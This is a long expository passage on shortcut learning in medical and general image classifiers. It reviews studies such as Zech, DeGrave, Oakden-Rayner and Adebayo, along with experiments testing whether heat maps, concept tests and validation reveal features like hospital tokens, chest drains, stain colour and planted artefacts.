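The well-known heat map published by Zech and colleagues came from a network that identified the hospital where an X-ray was taken, not from their pneumonia model. The map divides each X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid. On individual NIH X-rays, it was hottest in a corner where a technician had placed a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers inferred that the network had learned to detect the token, and that a disease model could use the token as an indirect sign of pneumonia.

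But the network could have used many other features in that corner, such as the token's letter, typeface, brightness or position, or the mere presence of metal. Each cell is also 32 pixels wide and includes some of the surrounding film, whose border or image compression might differ between hospitals. The study didn't test any of these features separately, for example by swapping tokens between hospitals.

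The researchers found that the token probably wasn't necessary to identify an NIH film. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. The token stands out on the published maps because the researchers subtracted the average over all cells, which removed most of this widespread evidence. The count of 36 may somewhat overstate the number of independent clues, because each cell also draws on pixels outside its own square and some may have picked up the token from a distance. Still, the result suggests a feature spread across the film, perhaps a difference in how each hospital took, processed or compressed its films.

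The experiment that bears on the pneumonia model left the films unedited and changed the mix of patients. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
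|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on films from the same two hospitals, but they did worse than the balanced model on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a proxy for the disease. The films contain many signs of which hospital they came from, and this experiment can't show which of those signs the models used.

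*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the researchers, shows maps from disease models. The map from a model for enlarged hearts highlighted the heart, but also the word PORTABLE and the side marker. In one pneumonia map, the most suspicious parts of the lung had negative weight and the lower edges of the film had the strongest positive weight, yet the model ranked this patient above 97% of the others.

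The post suggests that the models learned to recognise films from portable machines because those machines are used for patients too ill to leave their beds. That would explain the heat on the label, the marker and the edges, but the edges could also reflect the scanner's location in the hospital or the habits of the radiologist who reads its films. The NIH data don't record which films came from portable machines, so the author couldn't check.

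### COVID-19 and the swapped markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online repository that collected them from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

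The networks did well on new films from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the films came from one region. These networks also did well on their own data and badly on the other collection.

DeGrave and colleagues considered less troubling explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity didn't explain it. Some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs in the lungs, which would make their films impossible to classify. But the gap remained when the team counted only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

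The team next made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here films without COVID-19, instead of using one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The method is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to it, and the maps needed support from other tests. The researchers had chosen it partly because they believed it was guaranteed to credit important pixels and no others.

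One of these used a *generative adversarial network*, a system that learns to produce realistic images. The researchers trained one generator to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the generated films from real ones, and trained the generators to produce films that those networks would misclassify as real. They also required that converting a film and then converting it back should reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

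The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the film's borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, but a classifier needn't use all of them. The classifiers reliably assigned the translated films to the new class, so they must have responded to something the generators changed. Because the lungs, markers and borders changed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

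The researchers tested the side markers alone by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 on the logarithmic scale), and the positive film's odds fell by a factor of nearly 300 (5.63 on that scale).

Because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more, so pasting alone doesn't explain the marker's effect on these films. But random patches don't usually contain lettering, so this control can't show whether the effect came from the marker's style, letter or brightness. Swapping markers that differ in only one of these respects would test each separately.

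The shoulders tended to lie at the upper edge of the COVID-positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones, because the patients were positioned differently. DeGrave and colleagues took the region around the collarbones in a negative film and moved it to the top corners. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, a larger rise than 996 of 1,000 random patches produced when moved to the same corners. The heat map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

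Here only the position of the content changed. The random patches show that covering the corners doesn't explain the effect, and the original film shows that the presence of shoulders doesn't either. The network was apparently using shoulders at the top of the frame, a feature that combines content and position. A map of the positive films would highlight the shoulders without showing that their height mattered.

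The same difference in positioning appeared in the Spanish films, so a network that used this shortcut could gain some of its accuracy there without detecting the disease. The team also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. These networks worked well on films from new hospitals. If sex or X-ray direction is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a classifier could use it at both.

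For sex and X-ray direction, this shows only that such a shortcut is possible. The evidence for positioning is stronger because the collarbone test showed that a classifier responded to it. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital reveals shortcuts that fail there, but shortcuts that still work raise the score. This is one reason researchers disagree about how much external validation can prove.

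### Models that learned without labels

The classifiers so far learned their shortcuts from labelled pictures. Many developers now start with a *foundation model*, which has learned general descriptions of images without task-specific labels, and add a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD warned of this in 2025 when its scientists published *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, the final version of the study by Kauffmann and colleagues that included the defect detector.

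A foundation model gives no class score to explain, so the team explained the similarity between pictures instead. Their method, BiLRP, takes two pictures that the model represents similarly and divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture. The result looks like lines drawn between the two pictures.

They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, using the NIH films and the online COVID-19 repository, two of the sources that DeGrave and colleagues had combined. For pairs of COVID-19 films, the lines joined bits of text. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP scored 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH films, but it wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 healthy films from the repository as COVID-19.

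Kauffmann and colleagues plausibly attribute these false alarms to the text, but we can't tell from the error rate alone whether the classifier responded to text or to another trait of the repository. All the positive films came from the repository and most of the healthy training films came from the NIH, so a classifier that responded to the cropping of published figures, for example, would also raise false alarms on the repository's healthy films.

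The evidence is better for trucks. The researchers built classifiers for eight kinds of truck on three general-purpose models (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). In CLIP, the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks came partly from a logo printed in the lower left corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test picture, the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of the other two hardly changed.

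The team then removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the originals stayed about the same. This is evidence about the feature as well as its location, because the team chose the channels by what they responded to. But those channels might also respond to other fine, high-contrast patterns.

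In pictures of people holding fish, Barlow Twins, SimCLR and CLIP all linked the people and ignored the fish. When every test picture contained people and the classes were rebalanced, the accuracy of a fish classifier fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins, from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR, and from 86.5% to 83.8% with CLIP. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with labels fell by two percentage points.

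Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so text in a picture is often useful. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise that two cropped views come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle will appear in both. This explanation fits the differences between the models. But CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

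### Which shortcuts get found

Each of these cases proves that a model used a shortcut, but we can learn little from them about how common shortcuts are or what they usually look like, because some shortcuts are much easier to find than others.

A copyright tag is about as easy to spot and test as a shortcut can be. It appears as a small bright spot on the heat map, it is plainly not part of a horse, and anyone can name it, erase it and paste it elsewhere. Yet it went unnoticed for years in a benchmark that many researchers used. The padding around the aeroplanes was just as visible on the heat maps, but it looked so ordinary that people overlooked it until a computer grouped the maps.

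Diffuse features are even harder to show on a heat map, which has no obvious way to display a reversal of the whole picture. Mount Sinai's emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their films with black and white reversed. The films also carried distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they looked through the films by hand, after a network had separated the departments perfectly. The metal token became the famous example, although it was only one of many signs of the hospital.

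Reviews show the same pattern to some extent. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists watermarks, backgrounds and hospital identifiers among the shortcuts researchers have reported. It also lists diffuse features such as textures and scanner properties, but investigators often need something other than an ordinary heat map to find these, as with the fine detail that misled the defect detector.

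The way researchers count shortcuts can add to the bias. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat maps with outlines of the true defects and found that every model it tested relied on the wrong evidence in at least some cases. This comparison counts only heat outside the outline, so it would miss a detector that responds to the wrong property of the defect itself, such as the glare on a scratch.

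## Cases where the heat map pointed to the right place

### A drain in the collapsed lung

A shortcut can lie inside the region a doctor would examine. A collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, occurs when air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain lies where the disease is, so a heat map centred there would look right whether the network had recognised the air or the tube.

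Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, discovered this problem without a heat map. They studied a public copy of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH films to recognise 14 chest conditions. A radiologist reviewed its false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then checked every pneumothorax film in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without a drain matter more, because an untreated collapse can kill, while a patient with a drain is already being treated.

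This gap could arise even if the network ignored the drain, because doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see. A stronger test needs films that show a drain but no collapse. For *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues assembled 6,434 films of patients lying on their backs and recorded the size of each collapse and the presence of tubes. CheXNet had an AUC of 0.765 for collapses on one side of the chest. This rose to as much as 0.875 when the team compared films showing both a large collapse and a tube with films showing neither. Neither CheXNet nor a second network could distinguish films with a collapse but no tube from films with a tube but no collapse.

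The size of the collapse can't explain that failure, because the controls had no visible collapse. Either the tube or something that usually accompanies one must have raised their scores. The team acknowledged in a later paper that some of these controls may have had a little leftover air that no radiologist could see on the film.

Even if the tube is responsible, the network could be using it in two ways. It may have learned that a drain usually means a collapsed lung, or it may mistake the tube for the edge of the lung, which appears as a thin line when the lung collapses. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes among the common causes of false alarms, along with skin folds and the edges of ribs. To tell which, an auditor could compare films with drains against films with other thin lines in the same place.

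The later paper, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), suggests that training a network to find the right place isn't enough. The team used outlines of the lung's edge on 2,349 films to train a network to detect a collapse and mark its location. They tested it on 677 one-sided collapses, 75% of which had tubes, and 2,302 controls, 13% of which had tubes. Its AUC was 0.767 for collapses with a tube and 0.601 for those without. Like CheXNet, it completely failed to distinguish collapses without tubes from controls with tubes.

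A further version was trained with outlines for every positive film. Its AUC was 0.892 for collapses with a tube and 0.831 for those without, which narrowed the gap to 0.061. It was also trained on films from several more clinics, which may account for part of the improvement.

The drain can also make a network appear biased by sex. Earlier studies had found that networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reproduced this difference on data in which drains were more common in one sex, but found no significant difference when drains were balanced between men and women.

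### The edge of the heart

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) included heat maps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*. They trained ten published network designs on 20,515 films from 25 British hospital centres. For the most accurate network, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, namely the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer gradient map also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and lettering.

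The outline of the heart depends heavily on the direction of the X-rays. Technicians normally take films from back to front, but they take them from front to back when patients are too ill to get into position. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 films and 65% of the others were front-to-back. The network also raised more false alarms on front-to-back films, so the team suspected it was using the direction as a shortcut.

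This evidence is weaker than the evidence about drains. Patients whose films are front-to-back tend to be sicker, and the network often mistook other kinds of pneumonia for COVID-19, so real lung disease could have caused some of the extra false alarms. Films of the same patients taken in both directions on the same day would help separate the effect of disease from the effect of film direction.

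Harkness and colleagues also retrained their best networks on films cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. Cropping removed lettering outside the chest but left the heart in view. The retrained version of the most accurate network raised even more false alarms on front-to-back films than the original did. On patients with other kinds of pneumonia, its error rate was 51%, compared with 40% for the original.

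### The colour of the stain

Before a pathologist examines a tumour slide, a laboratory stains the tissue with blue-purple haematoxylin and pink eosin. The exact colours depend on the laboratory's recipe and how long each stain stays on the slide. Because the stains colour the tumour cells too, a heat map centred on those cells can't show whether the network used their shape or colour.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of slides from many hospitals. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network that used the patients' clinical details instead of the slides averaged 0.623. The networks' performance fell only modestly when software standardised the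 slides' colours, and the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

The team then tested whether networks used these signs of the hospital to predict other things, such as mutations and survival. They trained each network once with the usual procedure, which allows slides from one hospital in both the training set and the test set, and once with a stricter procedure, which keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same set. Of the 56 outcomes that the networks could predict under the usual procedure, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 could no longer be predicted. For breast cancer slides, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Predictions with a clear basis in the tissue, such as the grade of head and neck tumours, barely changed, so the stricter procedure doesn't make every task harder.

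This experiment shows that the network relied on the hospital, but not that the stain was the reason. Howard and colleagues investigated the stain without heat maps. They arranged the breast cancer slides by how the network represented them, and the slides changed gradually from blue-purple to pink. They also took slides from a single hospital and gave some of them an artificial stain. A network picked these out perfectly, and it still had an AUC of 0.934 after a greyscale correction. A difference in stain is therefore enough for a network to identify a group of slides, but the hospitals also differ in their scanners and image compression, and the team couldn't fully separate these from colour.

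A network trained only to recognise cancer can still encode which institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* examined two networks with the same structure on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. The internal features of the network trained on ordinary photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while those of the network trained to classify cancers in this archive did so with over 86% accuracy. Training on slides may have made the second network better at describing tissue of any kind, so the difference doesn't prove that it used the institution to recognise cancer.

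### Race without a location

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which many radiologists believe is almost impossible. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest films, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a collection that was not used to train them.

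The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. The networks still performed well on films that kept only fine detail, even when the researchers could no longer tell the pictures were X-rays. Removing any one square of a 3 by 3 grid made little difference. In most cases, a single square gave almost the same performance as the whole film.

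Gichoya and colleagues computed saliency maps, but no region stood out consistently. Covering the highlighted regions reduced performance, though the AUC remained at least 0.67. Those regions therefore contained some of the evidence, with much more elsewhere in the image.

Later research offers some candidates for the feature. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, identified race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey in the films. Shuffling the pixels would not change these counts, so no heat map could show where this feature lies. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the effect to how staff take and process the films. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound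 videos of the heart transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race directly, so none of this proves that a network trained to detect disease uses race. But MIT News (2024) reported that the diagnostic models that were best at predicting demographics also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. We would expect this if the models used demographic shortcuts, although the correlation alone doesn't show that they did.

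### Beans, beer and heartbeats

In 2024 Hill and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or avoided refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, although a knee contains no plausible sign of either habit. According to Dartmouth Health, where the team works, it relied on differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the network learned other hidden patterns instead. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same team, had already shown that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy.

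*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the saliency maps that accompanied the bean predictions as spurious. We can recognise the problem because the task is absurd. A map centred on the joint would have looked sensible beside a prediction of arthritis, even if the network had used the same clues about the clinic. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review, found that 97% of the studies it covered had trained models on that collection. Many serious knee models therefore had access to similar clues, though they may not have used them.

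Heart traces present the opposite difficulty, because they may contain a real signal that doctors don't know how to describe. An electrocardiogram shows the heart's electrical activity as a line that repeats with each beat. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from ten-second traces. It was right 74% of the time. They made 919 Grad-CAM maps for correct predictions, and two physicians examined a sample. Neither could name a part of the heartbeat that the maps consistently highlighted. The maps usually marked different parts of different beats, and the physicians trusted the network less after seeing them.

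In an earlier study, the same heat-map method highlighted one slope in the heartbeat. Storås and colleagues suggest that their maps were less clear because the network processed ten seconds of heartbeats instead of one averaged beat. The maps also had low resolution, and some of the recordings were noisy. The panel also had only two physicians, so the study can't rule out a recognisable feature.

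About 93% of the maps for women were almost entirely dark, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians proposed that the network had learned patterns typical of men and labelled a trace female when it didn't find them. If they are right, the evidence for "female" is the absence of those patterns, which a heat map can't highlight.

### Validation instead of explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a doctor can't tell from a hot region which feature inside it the network used. A hot region on a chest X-ray may cover a cloudy part of the lung, the border of the heart and a trace of image processing. The doctor may assume that the network used the cloudiness, because the doctor would have. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises an argument by Babic and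 colleagues, who call this kind of false confidence "ersatz understanding".

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore think current explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both at the hospitals that supplied the training data and elsewhere. Validation is a reasonable way to find out how often a model is right, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a heat map.

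The cases in this section show why external validation can miss a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains can score well on images from a hospital that was not in its training data. CheXNet's AUC of 0.765 in the German study did not reveal that it failed on collapses without drains when the controls had them. Howard and colleagues warn that a model may pass external validation and still retain biases from a hospital's staining. DeGrave and colleagues found that a difference in positioning recurred in their Spanish films.

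The British COVID-19 network is another example. Its AUC was 0.75 on new films from the training hospitals and 0.78 in Leeds, which had supplied no training data. Yet the extra false alarms on front-to-back films occurred in Leeds. At a hospital in Granada, the AUC was 0.71 and the network detected 30% of COVID-19 cases, compared with 65% in Leeds. All the Granada films were back-to-front, so a network that relied on the front-to-back direction as a sign of COVID-19 would have lost that clue. But Granada also defined a positive film differently, so the fall may have nothing to do with direction.

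Critics of explanation can fairly reply that the heat maps didn't settle these cases either. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner both worked on the race study, in which saliency maps identified no consistent region. That study recommends auditing performance separately by race, sex and age, and Oakden-Rayner's earlier work on drains recommends measuring it on clinically important subgroups. On this view, the German study shows what rigorous validation should look like, since it exposed the reliance on tubes by dividing the patients into the right groups.

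But researchers can only make such a comparison if they know which groups to create and have the necessary labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a large public collection that doesn't record which films show a drain. It trained another network to predict this, with an AUC of 0.84 on a balanced test of 60 films, and discarded the films on which that network was uncertain. A stain or a scanner setting may be even harder to label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that tables of patient characteristics can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image.

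In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation despite doubts about its reliability. Their position has some support because auditors must choose subgroups, and an explanation might suggest a feature that nobody had thought to record. But a map that only highlights the lung won't do this. In the drain study, a radiologist who looked at the network's mistakes suggested the feature.

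Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate that step. They grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal features and compared the group with the most errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of films in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so the method would have drawn attention to them. On bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate films with metal implants from the rest, with implants appearing in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group. Even when the groups differ, someone still has to look at the films and work out what they have in common.

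## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

We can't be certain whether a heat map of CheXNet is right because nobody knows for certain which features CheXNet uses. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a shortcut. They add an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a network. They then compare explanations of the network with the shortcut they planted.

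### Checking that the network uses the shortcut

Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. The background predicted the label perfectly, so the benchmark's designers treated it as the correct thing to highlight. But a network trained on those pictures did well on the animal alone, on the background alone and on both together. A heat map centred on the dog would therefore have counted as wrong even if it correctly showed what the network used.

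Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, test for reliance by adding the artefact to clean images. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network chooses for a clean image $x$, and let $x+s$ be the same image with artefact $s$. If the artefact accompanied class $j$ in training, the network's *spurious score* is

$$P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

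If the network assigns 100 clean hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the team adds a tag, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of their artefacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

Zhou and colleagues instead kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added the artefact to every picture whose new label was positive. A network that ignored the artefact could expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r=0.5$. A network that scores 95% on 200 new pictures at that setting must be using the artefact, because luck couldn't plausibly produce that result.

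Both procedures establish reliance on the artefact as a whole, not on any one of its features.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artefacts they planted were a tag with the letters MGH, two vertical stripes and a blurred background. They tested four kinds of heat map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network).

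They compared maps with a standard measure of visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The "ideal" map in the table has heat on the artefact and nowhere else. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
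| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The top row covers an auditor who already suspects the tag and looks at tagged images. All four methods put a good deal of heat on the tag, but the next row shows that they also put heat on it when the network wasn't using it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). Heat on the tag is therefore a good reason to test whether the network relies on it, but weak evidence that it does.

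The maps did much worse on the blur, scoring no higher than 0.35 on any of the three datasets. An appendix gives far higher figures for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, using an undefined measure, so it's unclear how badly the maps failed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on the artefact. They trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species, and altered part of each positive picture with a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy networks reached accuracy above 95%. Since the original labels were random, almost all the heat should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five heat-map methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its heat in altered regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected if heat were scattered at random.

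When the team varied how visible the artefacts were, only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend. It did better on the more obvious watermarks, which a person could most easily spot without it.

The maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can label a picture negative because the watermark is missing, and an accurate map would then highlight the empty place where the watermark would have been. The physicians explained the dark maps of women's heart traces in a similar way.

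In another test, Zhou and colleagues let the original labels keep some of their meaning. Suppose a network is always right, and the picture without the artefact would allow an accuracy of at most $r$. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the artefact raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added before the rest of the picture, and by at least $1-r$ if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, which is at least $0.75-r/2$. The total gain over guessing is 0.5, so the artefact should get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, or 80% if $r=0.7$.

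SHAP's maps followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. The mismatch isn't strictly an error, because the calculation divides up accuracy over many pictures, while SHAP divides up the score for one picture. But an auditor can't infer how much the artefact contributes to accuracy from its share of the heat.

### When nobody has suggested the artefact

An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at a tagged image, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the shortcut and normal models' maps on clean images. They concluded that the maps would not alert an auditor to the shortcut. Guided backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 supports this conclusion. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the team's own scale, so their maps did differ between the two models. That difference wouldn't necessarily alert an auditor,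 who normally has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal networks might also produce rather different maps.

The team also tried a concept test called TCAV. The auditor supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the test measures how strongly a class score depends on that concept. This can identify a feature as well as a place, if the examples isolate the feature. The test detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It detected the blur poorly, even when they supplied blur as a concept.

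When the researchers supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for the shortcut and normal models didn't differ significantly. ACE, an automated version, cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

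| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV results gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. The team concluded that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't received a warning.

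That is a fair summary if success means rejecting the model, but the explanations had some effect. Without a warning, the median rating of the shortcut model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. SmoothGrad and TCAV users also rated the shortcut model lower than the normal one. The training images may just have made people more cautious, since the normal model also got a 3. Still, a middling rating of 3 would be a poor safeguard for a hospital deciding whether to use a model.

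Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity scores. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, compared with 1 for a perfect map.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 networks in each group, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

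The team used two sets of computer-generated shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier detected from an integrated-gradients map whether the network relied on a small square (100% accuracy), a stripe (99.6%) or noise spread over the whole image (98.7%). On the flat shapes, its accuracy was 80%, 83% and 72%. Its accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes was at least 98% even for images that had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut.

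This shows that the maps contain information about reliance, at least for simple shapes. But the classifier needed 140 networks whose reliance on that artefact was already known, so somebody had to think of the artefact first. Cardozo and colleagues also always compared networks that used an artefact with networks that didn't, and never tested whether the classifier could separate two networks that used different features of the same square.

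### Rules that combine several objects

Real networks may combine evidence from several places. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* with tiny black images that could contain a letter, a large box and a small box in random positions. The letter could be A, B or missing, and each box could be present or missing, which gave 12 combinations. By choosing the label for each combination, the researchers could train a network to follow a particular rule. They confirmed that the network followed the rule on new images from every combination, including images that differed in only one object.

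The experiments tested ten heat-map methods on seven rules. A map counted as correct if its overlap with the relevant objects exceeded 0.5. Most methods did reasonably well on average when one object determined the answer, though all of them failed in some cases. None reached 0.5 on average when the rule combined several objects. The maps for different rules also became hard to tell apart by eye. Tests with natural backgrounds gave similar but generally worse results.

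Even a perfect map wouldn't always have identified the rule. Here are three of the rules, applied to images that all contain the letter B:

| Rule | Both boxes | Large box only | Small box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 only if both boxes are present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If the small box is present, answer 1 only if the large one is too; otherwise answer 1 for B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| If the large box is present, answer 1 only if the small one is too; otherwise answer 1 for B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

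For the image with both boxes, the benchmark's correct map has heat on the two boxes and none on the letter under all three rules. A method could therefore get a perfect score on that image without showing which rule the network follows. The network's answers on the other two images are enough to tell the rules apart without a heat map.

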